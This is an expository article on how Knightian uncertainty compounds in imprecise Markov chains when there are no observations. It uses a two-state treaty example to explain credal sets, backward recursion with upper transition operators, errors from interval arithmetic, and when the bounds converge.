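# How Knightian uncertainty compounds over long horizons without informative observations

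## What does it mean to be uncertain about the probabilities of change?

Knightian uncertainty, named after the American economist Frank Knight, is uncertainty for which one has no grounds to settle on a single probability. It differs from the uncertainty of a casino game, where the odds are known. To forecast where a system will be in fifty steps, a forecaster uses the probabilities of change fifty times, so a doubt about them that hardly matters one step ahead comes back at every step. Such doubts may accumulate until the forecast rules nothing out, or they may level off well short of that. Which happens is a mathematical question whose answer depends on the system.

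The tools for answering this question come mostly from imprecise probability, which uses a set of probabilities where ordinary statistics uses one. The statistician Peter Walley set out its theory in a 1991 book. Work on systems that change began earlier and partly independently. De Cooman, Hermans and Quaeghebeur (2008), in *Imprecise Markov Chains and Their Limit Behaviour*, trace it to a 1973 study of decision-making by Satia and Lave, and trace the mathematics to Hartfiel and Seneta in the early 1980s.

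### Risk, uncertainty and one half

Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, observed that a champagne maker who loses a steady share of bottles to bursting can add the loss to the price like any other cost. Fire insurance also turns losses into a regular cost, by pooling many buildings. But a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge the works has no table of similar cases to consult, because the decision is too unlike any other. Knight distinguished probabilities that can be calculated, as with a perfect die, or counted, as with fires in a town, from estimates, for which there is "no valid basis of any kind for classifying instances". He called the measurable kinds "risk" and reserved "uncertainty" for the estimates.

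Knight was less strict about the distinction between risk and uncertainty than the later use of his name suggests. He admitted that someone who knows only that an urn holds red and black balls would in practice have to bet as if the chances were equal. He also thought the distinction made no difference to conduct when a person faces a single, isolated case. If that settled the matter, using a range of probabilities for the urn would lead to the same bets as using one half.

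A single probability may not show how uncertain we are about it. *Imprecise probability foundations* (Quaeghebeur, 2026) compares a coin that has landed heads once in two flips with one that has landed heads a million times in two million. The standard estimate of the chance of heads is 0.5 for both, though nobody would trust the two estimates equally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives the extreme case, in which the belief about a coin known to be fair is the single value 0.5, while the belief about a coin of wholly unknown bias is the entire interval from 0 to 1.

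The difference can also show up in what people choose. In a problem that Daniel Ellsberg made famous in 1961, an urn holds ninety marbles. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference requires red to be more probable than blue, and the second requires the reverse, since yellow counts equally on both sides. No single assignment of probabilities fits both preferences, but a set of them can if it gives red exactly 1/3 and blue anything from 0 to 2/3, and if the person dislikes betting at unknown odds. This is evidence about how people choose, and only indirectly about how they ought to. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, some experiments find the pattern less common than its fame suggests, and Al-Najjar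 and Weinstein explain it as a habit of suspecting that whoever offers the bet has rigged it. Defenders of single probabilities also have replies, which need separate discussion.

Bets also give the ends of a range a practical meaning. For a ticket that pays one dollar if an event happens, the lower probability is the highest price at which a person would buy it, and the upper probability is the lowest price at which they would sell it. Between the two prices, they do neither. With a single probability the two prices are equal, so at any price at least one side of the bet is acceptable. De Cooman and Hermans, in *Imprecise probability trees* (2008), describe this as the Bayesian's complete decisiveness, meaning that there is always a best choice, however little one knows. They doubt that this is realistic, so they prefer models that allow indecision. The philosopher Isaac Levi, quoted in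 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, thought that declining to name a number could reflect "a very clear and cool judgement" that the evidence does not support one.

Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, describes a continuum from "bounded" uncertainty, where one knows only that a probability lies within some range, say 10% to 20%, to "pure" Knightian uncertainty, the extreme case where one cannot give even a range. A probability known only to lie between 1.99% and 2% is nearly a risk, while one known only to lie between 1% and 99% is nearly pure uncertainty. He also rejects the old advice to treat unknown probabilities as equal, because by hypothesis there is no reason to think they are. In Sunstein's terms, bounded uncertainty about each step might turn into pure uncertainty about the distant future over a long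 horizon.

### Credal sets

A credal set is a closed convex set of probability distributions that together represent a state of belief. "Convex" means that every weighted average of two distributions in the set is also in the set. "Closed" means that the set includes its boundary, so a smallest and a largest value always exist.

De Cooman and colleagues give the example of a credal set containing all distributions in which no outcome has a probability above 1/2. With three outcomes a, b and c, the set is a triangle. At each corner, two outcomes have probability 1/2 and the third has probability 0. The distributions in which at least one outcome has a probability of 1/2 or more do not form a credal set, because averaging them can give a distribution outside the set. For example, certainty of a, certainty of b and certainty of c all belong to the set, but their average gives each outcome a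 probability of only 1/3.

A payoff assigns a number to each outcome, for instance 10 to a, 4 to b and 0 to c. Each distribution in the triangle gives this payoff an expected value. The smallest of these is the lower expectation and the largest is the upper expectation. Because expected value is linear in the probabilities, both occur at corners of the triangle. The corners give 7, 5 and 2, so the lower expectation is 2 and the upper expectation is 7. The lower and upper probabilities of an event are the lower and upper expectations of a payoff that is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. In the triangle, the probability of a runs from 0 to 1/2, and that of "a or b" from 1/2 to 1. The lower probability of an event is always 1 minus the upper probability of the event not happening.

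The width of the range is the upper probability minus the lower, here 1/2 for either event. A belief is vacuous if it rules nothing out. Its credal set then contains every distribution, and every event that is neither certain nor impossible has width 1. A range can also be wide because the evidence conflicts, so width does not always measure how little evidence there is. If one witness says a coin is biased towards heads and an equally reliable witness says it is biased towards tails, the range is wide although there is plenty of testimony.

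A range also holds less information than the set of probabilities it summarizes, as a medical example from Quaeghebeur shows. A cheap test on eight people cannot distinguish blood group A from group B. Five people are A or B, one is AB and two are O. The share of A might be anything from 0 to 5/8, and so might the share of B, although the two must add up to 5/8. Two treatments differ in how well they work for each group, but on these data both have an expected effectiveness between 0.425 and 0.4875. The first treatment does best if all five people are B, which is when the second does worst. The two ranges alone don't show this, or that the treatments are equally good only if A and B have equal shares.

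### Markov chains, precise and imprecise

A Markov chain models a system that is in one of a finite number of states at each moment and may change state by the next. It needs a probability distribution for the starting state and, for each state, a distribution over the next state. Its defining property is that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state, not on earlier ones.

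Suppose a system has two states, a and b, and stays where it is with probability 0.85 at every step. If it starts in a, it has a 0.85 probability of being there after one step. It can be in a after two steps by either staying twice or leaving and coming back, so the probability is 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.745. Longer forecasts repeat the same calculation.

An imprecise Markov chain puts a credal set wherever the ordinary chain has a distribution: one set for the starting state, and one for the step out of each state. De Cooman and colleagues explain what this commits one to by way of a tree of possible histories. At each branching point one picks a distribution from the set that belongs to the current state. Once every point has one, the result is an ordinary probability tree, from which one can calculate any probability one likes. A different round of picks gives a different tree. The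 imprecise chain stands for all of these trees at once, and its lower and upper expectations are the extremes across them. (More familiar kinds of sensitivity analysis make small changes around one reference model and see how fast the answer moves.)

The set of allowed probabilities depends only on the present state, but the choice from that set may depend on the whole history. For example, the system might leave state a with one probability on its first visit and another on its second, as long as both lie in the set. Many of the trees in an imprecise Markov chain are therefore not Markov chains themselves.

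### A running example

One simple way to construct a credal set is the contamination model, which gives a precise model weight 1 − ε and total ignorance weight ε. If p is the precise model's distribution for the next step, the set contains every distribution of the form (1 − ε)p + εq, where q can be any distribution.

For example, in the two-state system, let a mean that a treaty is in force and b that it has lapsed, with one step per year. The best available model gives the system a 0.85 probability of staying in its current state at each step, and the forecaster trusts this model with weight 0.9, so ε = 0.1. If the system is in a, the model contributes 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765 to the probability of staying there. The remaining weight of 0.1 might go entirely to b, which leaves the probability at 0.765, or entirely to a, which raises it to 0.865. By the same reasoning, if the system is in b, the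 probability of moving to a is between 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.135 and 0.235.

| Present state | Probability that the next state is a | Probability that the next state is b |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.765 to 0.865 | 0.135 to 0.235 |
| b | 0.135 to 0.235 | 0.765 to 0.865 |

Every range in the table has width ε = 0.1. This is the share of the probability that the forecaster leaves unspecified, not a 10% probability that the model is wrong in some particular way. With only two states, one number fixes the whole distribution, so each credal set takes its simplest form, an interval for that number.

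De Cooman and colleagues analyse a similar system. They also use ε = 0.1, but their best model stays in its current state with probability 0.15 and switches with probability 0.85, so their system tends to alternate, while the treaty tends to last. They point out that contamination gives every transition an upper probability of at least ε, including transitions that the best model excludes. This changes little in the treaty example, because the model already allows every transition, but it would matter a great deal for a model in which some change is supposed to be permanent.

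### Going without observations

"No informative observations" means that beliefs are carried forward by the model alone, either because nobody observes the system or because what they observe is equally probable in every state. An informative observation can remove the uncertainty that has built up. If a forecaster learns in year ten that the treaty is in force, the range for year eleven is 0.765 to 0.865, exactly as it would be one year after a start in a. A long record of observed changes might also show how often treaties lapse, and so justify a smaller ε.

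Imprecision can enter such a forecast in three places, and it behaves differently in each.

The probability of the starting state may be imprecise. De Cooman and colleagues give an example in which the initial probability of a is between 0.6 and 0.9. Suppose the treaty forecaster begins with that range but is certain that the system has a probability of exactly 0.85 of staying in its current state each year. After a year, the probability of a is between 0.57 and 0.78. The width of the range has shrunk from 0.3 to 0.21 even though the forecaster has learned nothing. This happens because the system sometimes changes state, which makes its current state depend less on its starting state as time passes.

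The probabilities of change may be imprecise, as in the table. A forecaster who is certain that the treaty is in force today starts with width 0, but the imprecision in those probabilities increases the width to 0.1 after a year.

The interpretation of evidence may also be imprecise. Suppose an inspector reports that both parties to a treaty are complying. The forecaster may have only a range for how much more probable that report is if the treaty is in force than if it has lapsed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the standard rule for updating by likening a credal set to a committee. Each member updates separately on the report, except for any who had thought the report impossible, who are left out. The members' probabilities do not necessarily move closer together, and in cases known as dilation, every possible result of an observation widens the range for some event.

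Without informative observations, uncertainty about how to interpret evidence plays no role, which leaves uncertainty about the initial probabilities and about the probabilities of change. At each step, the dynamics shrink the range of probabilities carried over from the previous step, but imprecision in the probabilities of change adds some width back to that range.

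## How is a set of probabilities carried forward in time?

A forecaster needs the imprecise chain's lower and upper expectations to find out how much width remains after several steps. One way to find them is to list the probability trees compatible with the credal sets, but the number of trees grows very quickly. Only the corners of each set matter, and in the treaty example each set has two. For a treaty in force, they are staying probabilities of 0.765 and 0.865. Every branching point of the tree needs a separate choice of corner. A three-year tree that starts in a has 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 branching points, which allows 2⁷ = 128 combinations. An eight-year tree has 255 branching points, and the number of combinations has 77 digits.

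If the choice depends only on the year and the present state, and not on the rest of the history, there are still four combinations a year (two corners for each of two states), which makes 65,536 over eight years and about 10³⁰ over fifty. De Cooman and colleagues say that the computation needed to work through the trees generally grows exponentially with the number of steps. They show that calculating backwards from the final step gives the same bounds, with computation that grows only in proportion to the number of steps. For the treaty over fifty years, this takes a hundred small maximizations to find the upper bound and a hundred minimizations to find the lower.

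### The backward calculation

In the mid-17th century, Christiaan Huygens calculated expectations backwards to decide how to divide the stakes of an unfinished game. To do this, he drew what is probably the first recorded probability tree.

In an ordinary Markov chain, one can value a ticket that pays h(y) if the system ends in state y by working backward from the final step. One step before the end, the ticket is worth its expected payoff given the state at that time. It is therefore equivalent to a new ticket that pays that amount immediately. One can value the new ticket one step earlier in the same way, and repeat this until reaching the present.

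In an imprecise chain there are many expected values at each step, and for an upper bound one takes the largest. The upper transition operator, written T̄, is the rule that does this. For a payoff h and a present state x,

T̄h(x) = the largest value of Σ q(y)h(y) for any distribution q in the credal set of x,

where the sum runs over the possible next states y. So T̄ turns a payoff at the next step into a payoff at this step. The lower transition operator takes the smallest value instead. It needs no theory of its own, because the smallest expected value of a payoff is minus the largest expected value of the payoff with its sign reversed.

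What de Cooman and colleagues call the concatenation formula says that one obtains the upper expectation over many steps by applying this operator over and over:

upper expectation of h after n steps, starting from x = T̄ⁿh(x).

If the starting state is uncertain, the last step is to take the upper expectation of T̄ⁿh over the credal set for the starting state. If the credal sets differ from year to year in a known way, each year has its own operator, and one applies the final year's operator first. The formula also covers payoffs that depend on the whole path, but one then has to keep a separate value for each history that affects the payoff.

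### Why one step at a time is enough

De Cooman and colleagues prove that maximizing step by step gives the maximum over whole trees. This needs proof because the recursion might have combined choices that no single tree contains, which would have made it too cautious.

In any compatible tree, the expected payoff at a branching point is the average of the expected payoffs at the points directly after it, weighted by the tree's probabilities there. If none of those expected payoffs exceeds the upper expectation at its own point, their average cannot exceed the same weighted average of the upper expectations, which cannot exceed the maximum such average over the credal set. Repeating this argument from the last step back to the first shows that no compatible tree gives a higher expected payoff than the recursion.

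There is also a compatible tree that gives exactly as much. To build it, we start at the last branching points and pick a distribution at each that attains the maximum, which always exists because a credal set includes its boundary. We then move one step earlier, do the same for the payoff these picks produce, and continue to the root. Each pick comes from the credal set at its own branching point and doesn't restrict the others, so together they form a compatible tree.

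A lot depends on the picks not restricting each other. Škulj (2012), in *A classification of invariant distributions and convergence of imprecise Markov chains*, states a condition for this using transition matrices, which are tables with one row of next-step probabilities for each present state. The set of allowed matrices must have "separately specified rows", which means that replacing a row of one allowed matrix with the corresponding row of another always gives an allowed matrix.

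The condition can fail for natural beliefs. Suppose the treaty forecaster is sure that treaties and lapses are equally persistent but doesn't know how persistent. A 0.865 probability of staying in a then implies a 0.135 probability of returning from b, not the 0.235 used in the recursion. The highest probability of being in a after two years is 0.865² + 0.135² = 0.766, while the recursion gives 0.780. The recursion still gives a valid bound, but it is looser than the forecaster's beliefs imply. The same can happen if the unknown probabilities are constant over time.

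### The treaty one, two and three years ahead

Suppose the treaty is in force today, and a ticket pays 1 if the treaty is in force (state a) on some later date and 0 if it has lapsed (state b). One year before that date, the ticket's upper value is 0.865 in a and 0.235 in b, the upper ends of the one-step ranges.

Two years before the date, suppose the system is in a. The probability of staying there can be anything from 0.765 to 0.865, and since the ticket will be worth more in a than in b, the largest value comes from 0.865:

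0.865 × 0.865 + 0.135 × 0.235 = 0.780.

If the system is in b instead, the highest probability of returning to a gives the largest value, 0.235 × 0.865 + 0.765 × 0.235 = 0.383. The next step back uses these two values: 0.865 × 0.780 + 0.135 × 0.383 = 0.726. The lowest probabilities of being in a, 0.765 and 0.135, give the lower values in the same way.

| Years to go | Upper value in a | Upper value in b | Lower value in a | Lower value in b |
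|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.865 | 0.235 | 0.765 | 0.135 |
| 2 | 0.780 | 0.383 | 0.617 | 0.220 |
| 3 | 0.726 | 0.476 | 0.524 | 0.274 |

Because the credal sets are the same every year, the row for three years to go also gives the forecast three years ahead. If a treaty is in force now, the probability that it is in force is between 0.765 and 0.865 after one year, between 0.617 and 0.780 after two, and between 0.524 and 0.726 after three. The width of the interval grows from 0.1 to 0.163 to 0.203, so each year adds less than the year before.

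For contamination models, de Cooman and colleagues also derive the result of the recursion in closed form. If T is the ordinary transition operator of the best available model, then

T̄ⁿh = (1 − ε)ⁿTⁿh + ε[max h + (1 − ε) max Th + … + (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻¹ max Tⁿ⁻¹h].

The best model governs all n steps with weight (1 − ε)ⁿ. In the remaining cases there is some last step at which total ignorance takes over. For an upper bound, one supposes that this step leads to whichever state is most favourable, and lets the best model run from there to the end. Two years ahead for the treaty, this gives 0.81 × 0.745 + 0.1 × (1 + 0.9 × 0.85) = 0.780, as before. (The 0.745 is the best model's own two-year forecast.)

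The example also shows why the theory uses payoffs even though the forecaster may only want probabilities. A ticket that pays 1 or 0 corresponds to an event, but one year earlier it is worth 0.865 or 0.235, and a ticket with those payoffs corresponds to no event. *Sensitivity analysis for finite Markov chains in discrete time* (De Cooman, Hermans and Quaeghebeur, 2008) gives this as a reason for working with expectations from the start. Upper and lower probabilities are enough for a single complete history, because they only need to be multiplied. The probability that the treaty is in force in every one of the next three years is between 0.765³ = 0.448 and 0.865³ = 0.647. That range is lower than the range for being in force in the third year, because the treaty can lapse and return before then.

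Some questions have no fixed horizon, such as how long it will be until the treaty first lapses. *A Study of Imprecise Markov Chains* (De Cooman, De Bock and Lopatatzidis, 2014) extends the recursion to these questions. The upper expected time t until the first lapse satisfies t = 1 + 0.865t, because one year passes and then, with a probability of at most 0.865, the treaty is still in force and the wait begins again. The solution is 7.4 years. The lower expected time satisfies t = 1 + 0.765t, which gives 4.3 years. A difference of 0.1 in the yearly probability therefore changes the expected lifetime by about three years.

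### How a careless calculation creates uncertainty

The bounds above are exact. It is easy to accidentally compute much wider bounds and mistake the extra width for uncertainty about the world.

Suppose a forecaster keeps one range for the probability of a and another for the probability of b, and carries the two forward separately. After one year the upper bounds are 0.865 for a and 0.235 for b. To get the upper bound for a after two years, the forecaster multiplies each of these by the highest probability of being in a a year later and adds the results:

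0.865 × 0.865 + 0.235 × 0.235 = 0.803.

This supposes that the probability of a is 0.865 and the probability of b is 0.235 at the same time, but these sum to 1.1. If the probability of a is 0.865, the probability of b has to be 0.135, and the correct upper bound is 0.780. The error compounds because the sum of the two upper bounds grows by a factor of 1.1 every year.

| Years ahead | Exact range for a | Range when a and b are carried forward separately |
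|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.765 to 0.865 | 0.765 to 0.865 |
| 2 | 0.617 to 0.780 | 0.603 to 0.803 |
| 3 | 0.524 to 0.726 | 0.490 to 0.791 |
| 5 | 0.428 to 0.671 | 0.345 to 0.855 |
| 8 | 0.381 to 0.644 | 0.228 to 1.084 |

In the eighth year the upper bound passes 1, while the true bound is about 0.64. Capping it at 1 would hide the mistake without fixing it. The lower bound falls towards 0, so after a few decades the forecaster would report that the treaty's fate is entirely unknown. This conclusion would come from the mistaken arithmetic, because the credal sets support a much narrower range.

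Numerical analysts know this problem from interval arithmetic, in which a computer carries a range for each quantity instead of a single rounded number, to guarantee bounds on its results. *Taylor forms* (Neumaier, 2002) distinguishes several causes of excess width in such calculations, including dependence, where related quantities are treated as if they could vary independently. The treaty calculation has this problem because the probability of b is always 1 minus the probability of a.

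Another cause is wrapping. The exact set of possible values often has an awkward shape, so the computer encloses it in a box with sides parallel to the axes and from then on treats every point in the box as possible. *Rigorously Computed Orbits of Dynamical Systems without the Wrapping Effect* illustrates this with a rotation by 45 degrees. When a square is rotated by that angle about its centre, the smallest upright square that contains it is wider by a factor of √2. The computer then rotates this larger square and encloses it in the same way, so the width grows by √2 with every turn. After eight turns the original square would be back where it started, but the enclosure is sixteen times as wide.

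Wrapping also affects imprecise Markov chains with three or more states. In *Regular finite Markov chains with interval probabilities*, Škulj (2007) finds the set of possible distributions at the next step by multiplying every distribution that is possible now by every allowed transition matrix. After a few steps, these sets become too complicated to describe by lower and upper probabilities of events, so he replaces each set with the smallest set containing it that such bounds can describe, and continues from there. He notes that the resulting intervals are in general "wider than necessary", but that finding the exact ones is computationally difficult. With two states, the replacement loses no information, because a single interval describes the whole credal set. One can therefore safely carry the treaty's range forward by hand, provided the two probabilities sum to one.

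How much width this adds depends on the chain. In a three-state example, Škulj's long-run bounds for the probability of the third state are 0.244 and 0.419. As a check, he drew 100,000 transition matrices at random from the allowed set and calculated the long-run probabilities for each. These ranged from 0.275 to 0.413, so he concluded that the true bounds lay between the two results. Backward recursion with the same numbers gives the true bounds as 0.246 and 0.418. Škulj's lower bound was therefore only 0.002 too low, while the lowest sampled value was nearly 0.03 too high. Most of the sample's error arises because random draws rarely land near the corners of a credal set, where the extremes are. Using one particular matrix at every step already brings the probability down to 0.25.

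The small error in Škulj's bounds comes from a distribution that satisfies all of them but that no sequence of allowed transitions can produce. This distribution gives both the third state and the event "second or third" their lowest probabilities. Backward recursion avoids the error because it passes a payoff back one step at a time, using the original one-step credal sets each time, so it does not need to describe the set of distributions at intermediate steps.

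### From set-chains to upper expectations

Most earlier methods worked forwards in time. In *Sequential limits in Markov set-chains*, Hartfiel (1991) starts with a set of transition matrices and forms all products of two matrices from the set, then all products of three, and so on. The sequence of these sets of products is a Markov set-chain. Hartfiel's 1998 book, *Markov set-chains*, develops the theory for matrices that may fluctuate from one step to the next. Hartfiel and his collaborator Eugene Seneta did not formally base this work on imprecise probability, but Škulj remarks that they arrived at similar concepts and methods.

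Kozine and Utkin, apparently unaware of Hartfiel's work, approached the problem through interval probabilities. In *Interval-valued finite Markov chains* (2002), they put lower and upper bounds on each entry of the transition matrix and used linear programming to find matrices within those bounds. According to Škulj, their model assumes that the transition probabilities are precise and constant over time but not known exactly. Škulj dropped the assumption that they are constant and allowed bounds on the probability of any set of states as well as on single states.

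De Cooman and colleagues then replaced sets of matrices with upper expectations, which made the backward calculation possible. They proved that their bounds on the probability of being in some state at a given time are the same as those of a Markov set-chain with the same one-step credal sets. The backward method therefore quickly gives the bounds that Hartfiel's approach would reach by multiplying out all the matrices.

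The two models can give different answers to questions that involve more than one time. In a set-chain, the transition probabilities may depend on the step and the present state, but each member of the set is still a Markov chain. Imprecise Markov chains can also include trees that are not Markov chains, which is why De Cooman and colleagues call them only "superficially Markov".

An example from the earlier paper by de Cooman and colleagues shows the difference. At each step, a two-state system leaves its current state with a probability between 0 and 0.1. A fair coin decides the starting state, and the event of interest is that the system is in the other state two steps later. The upper probability of this event is 0.18 in the set-chain. It is 0.19 in the imprecise Markov chain, because the transition probabilities at the second step may depend on where the system began. A system that has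 left its starting state can then have no chance of returning at the second step, while one that is still there has a 0.1 chance of leaving.

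## Does the uncertainty grow until nothing is known?

Often it does not. In the treaty example, where each year widens the range by less than the year before, the width is 0.268 after ten years and never exceeds 0.271. In the long run, the probability that the treaty is in force lies between 0.365 and 0.635, which is vague but still rules out a good deal. With other systems, the forecaster does end up in total ignorance, sometimes despite knowing the one-step probabilities almost exactly.

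### When the bounds settle

The upper values of the treaty ticket show the bounds settling. The gap between its value if the treaty is in force and its value if the treaty has lapsed is 1 on the payoff date, 0.63 a year earlier, 0.397 two years earlier and 0.250 three years earlier, so each extra year before the payoff multiplies the gap by 0.63. Both values approach 0.635, so the upper bound for a distant payoff is almost the same whether the treaty is in force today or has lapsed. The lower values approach 0.365 in the same way.

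De Cooman and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in a wide class of imprecise Markov chains, which they call regularly absorbing. To state the condition, say that a system "can" be in a state if the upper probability of that state is above zero, meaning that at least one allowed choice of probabilities makes it possible. A chain is regularly absorbing if it meets two requirements:

- There is a group of states, the top class, such that from some step onwards the system can be in any state of the group at every step, wherever it started.
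- From every state outside the group, the lower probability of being in the group after some number of steps is above zero.

The requirement on the top class excludes systems with separate parts that cannot reach each other. It also excludes strict cycles, in which the system can be in a given state only at, for example, even-numbered steps. The requirement on outside states means that no allowed choice of probabilities keeps the system out of the top class forever. Škulj describes this as all the probability mass moving into the top class in the long run. In the treaty example, both states belong to the top class, so there are no outside states.

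If a chain with finitely many states is regularly absorbing and its credal sets are the same at every step, the credal set for the state after n steps converges as n grows. The limit is the same for every starting credal set, and it is the only credal set that a further step leaves unchanged. This generalizes the classical Perron–Frobenius theorem, by which an ordinary Markov chain without strict cycles or separate parts settles at one distribution. The generalized theorem does not cover a forecaster who trusts the model less for later years, because that forecaster's credal sets widen over time.

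Hermans and de Cooman (2012), in *Characterisation of ergodic upper transition operators*, prove the converse, so the bounds settle at values independent of the start exactly when the chain is regularly absorbing. The proof also shows why the condition uses both upper and lower probabilities. At each step back in time, every state's new upper value lies between the lowest and highest of the old ones, so the highest value can never rise and the lowest can never fall. Suppose both have stopped changing. Every state has some chance of reaching any state in the top class under a favourable choice of probabilities, so if a state in the top class had more than the lowest value, the lowest value would rise. All states in the top class must then have the lowest value. From any state outside the top class, the system has some chance of ending up in it even under the most favourable choice, so if an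 outside state had a higher value, the highest value would fall. All states must therefore have the same value.

The treaty example no longer meets the condition if a lapsed treaty never revives and the forecaster has no idea how probable a lapse is in any year. The top class is then the lapsed state alone, and the lower probability of reaching it from a treaty in force is 0, because the probability of a lapse might be 0 every year. The probability that the treaty is in force in a later year ranges from 0 to 1 if it is in force today, and is exactly 0 if it has already lapsed. These bounds reach their limits in the first year, but the limits depend on whether the treaty is in force today.

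De Bock, Erreygers and Persiau (2025), in *A convenient characterisation of convergent upper transition operators*, study this weaker kind of settling, in which the bounds converge, but possibly to different values for different starting states. They give a sufficient condition for it that can be checked in practice. De Cooman and colleagues point out that even when the bounds do not converge, the upper values in any finite chain with constant credal sets approach a repeating cycle.

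Testing whether a chain is regularly absorbing takes surprisingly little information. Hermans and de Cooman first draw an arrow from one state to another wherever the upper probability of a direct move is above zero, whatever its size. They then look for a single group of states, the top class, that the system can reach from everywhere, cannot leave, and does not cycle through in a fixed rhythm. Next, they list all the states outside the top class and repeatedly strike out those from which the upper probability of remaining among the listed states is below 1. The chain is regularly absorbing if this empties the list. In one of their examples, which has five states, the top class contains only state 1. The procedure strikes out states 3, 2 and 5, in that order. State 4 stays on the list because the probability of remaining there may be as high as 1, so the chain fails the test.

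### Settling at total ignorance

The theorem does not guarantee that the limiting credal set is small. De Cooman and colleagues give the example of a system whose transition probabilities are completely unknown, so it may move from any state to any other with any probability. This chain is regularly absorbing because every state can follow every other. After the first step, the bounds on the probability of any event that is neither certain nor impossible are 0 and 1 and stay there, so the chain converges to a vacuous belief.

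Hartfiel's earlier convergence theorem does not apply to this chain because one of the allowed transition matrices leaves every state unchanged, so a system that always follows it stays in its starting state. The theorem of de Cooman and colleagues covers more chains because it requires only the bounds to converge, not the individual processes within them. Even in the treaty example, the true probability need not converge. If the yearly probabilities of being in force were at the top of their ranges for twenty years, at the bottom for the next twenty, and so on, the probability would move between about 0.635 and 0.365 indefinitely.

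The limiting set can also be a single value. De Cooman and colleagues consider a system that fails once k of its components have failed, where experts can give only a range for each component's reliability. If every component has at least some fixed positive probability of failing, the probability that the system has failed approaches 1 as the number of components grows, whatever the exact reliabilities are.

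So a model that converges can have any long-run width from 0 to 1. A contamination model always converges, because it allows every transition and is therefore regularly absorbing, but its long-run width still has to be found.

### How wide the range becomes

The closed formula for contamination models gives the width directly. The upper bound contains the largest value of Tᵏh for each k, where T is the best model's transition operator and h the payoff, and the lower bound contains the smallest. Both bounds also contain the term (1 − ε)ⁿTⁿh, which cancels when one subtracts the lower from the upper. From a known start, this leaves

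width after n steps = ε[(max h − min h) + (1 − ε)(max Th − min Th) + … + (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻¹(max Tⁿ⁻¹h − min Tⁿ⁻¹h)].

Each difference in round brackets measures how much the present state affects the best model's forecast a given number of steps ahead. With two states and a ticket on a, the difference is 1 for zero steps ahead. For one step ahead, it is the probability that a comes next if the system is in a now, minus the same probability if it is in b now, which for the treaty is 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7. This difference is the second eigenvalue, λ, of the transition matrix (the first is always 1). The difference k steps ahead is |λ|ᵏ, or 0.49 for two steps and 0.343 for three.

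Writing r for (1 − ε)|λ|, the sum becomes ε(1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹), so

width after n steps = W(1 − rⁿ), where W = ε/(1 − r).

Each step multiplies the width of the range by r and adds ε, and the range stops growing when the two effects cancel. If the two states are symmetric, as in the treaty example, the long-run range is centred on one half. Without symmetry the centre is different, but the width formula is the same for any two-state chain.

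| System | ε | λ | r | Long-run width W | Steps to reach half of W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.63 | 0.27 | 2 |
| Memoryless system | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Perfect two-step cycle | 0.01 | −1 | 0.99 | 1 | 69 |
| Very persistent system | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.9801 | 0.50 | 35 |

For the treaty, W is 0.1/0.37 = 0.27, which gives a range from 0.365 to 0.635. De Cooman and colleagues analyse a system that tends to alternate, with λ = −0.7, and it settles at the same range. The width depends on the size of λ, not its sign, so a strong tendency to switch widens the range as much as an equally strong tendency to stay.

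In the memoryless system, the next state is a or b with equal probability whatever the present state is. Uncertainty therefore doesn't carry over from one step to the next, and the range for each state's probability is 0.45 to 0.55 after a thousand steps, the same as after one.

The opposite case is a perfect cycle, in which the best model moves the system from a to b and back without fail, so anyone who knows the present state can forecast the state at any future date by counting steps. If ε is 0, the width stays at 0, but for any ε above 0, however small, r is 1 − ε and W is 1. A single missed switch would put every later forecast out by one step, and the dynamics never correct the error. The forecaster can guarantee an unbroken run of n steps only with weight (1 − ε)ⁿ, which falls towards 0. With ε = 0.01, the weight falls to half after 69 steps. The same formula applies to a best model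 in which both states are absorbing, where λ is 1.

The very persistent system is perhaps the most instructive case, because its assumptions sound harmless. The forecaster gives the model a weight of 0.99, and under the model the system stays in its present state with probability 0.995. Each one-step range is only 0.01 wide. The width still grows to 0.50, nearly twice that of the treaty, although the doubt at each step is a tenth as large.

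W also equals ε/[ε + (1 − ε)(1 − |λ|)], where 1 − |λ| measures how much of the past's influence the system loses at each step. The long-run width depends on the size of the doubt relative to this rate of loss, and it is about one half when the two are about equal, as in the very persistent system. Mixing limits small doubts, but persistence magnifies them by a factor of 1/(1 − r), which is 2.7 for the treaty and 50 for the very persistent system. A forecaster therefore cannot judge a long-range forecast by the precision of the one-step probabilities alone.

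Uncertainty also levels off in models other than contamination models. *Imprecise Continuous-Time Markov Chains* (Erreygers and De Bock, 2017) gives exact bounds for a two-state system that can change at any moment, using the example of a person who is either healthy or sick. The person falls ill at a rate between 1/52 and 3/52 and recovers at a rate between 1/2 and 2. If the unit of time is a week, the person falls ill one to three times a year, and each illness lasts between half a week and two weeks on average. The range for the probability of being sick approaches its limit exponentially, and the formula gives a limit of about 0.01 to 0.10. The rates are uncertain by factors of three and four, but recovery is fast enough to keep the uncertainty from building up.

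Simulations of amino acid mutation also provide some evidence. Biologists compare protein sequences using PAM matrices, tables that give the chance that one amino acid mutates into another over a certain span of evolution. The entries are estimates, so their errors might accumulate over long timescales. De Cooman and colleagues report that Dhaenens, in a master's thesis, simulated this with imprecise Markov chains and found that the imprecision "did not blow up" even after many steps. This fits what the theory predicts for a system that mixes, though one set of simulations does not settle the matter for other biological models.

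### Measuring how fast a chain forgets

In chains with more than two states, no single λ determines the width as simply. The usual substitute is a coefficient of ergodicity, which measures how much the present state still matters one step later. For an ordinary Markov chain, it is the largest difference that the choice of present state can make to the probability of any event at the next step. For the treaty's best model, the coefficient is 0.7. When the coefficient is below 1, the gap between any two forecasts made from different starting points shrinks at every step to at most that fraction of its previous size.

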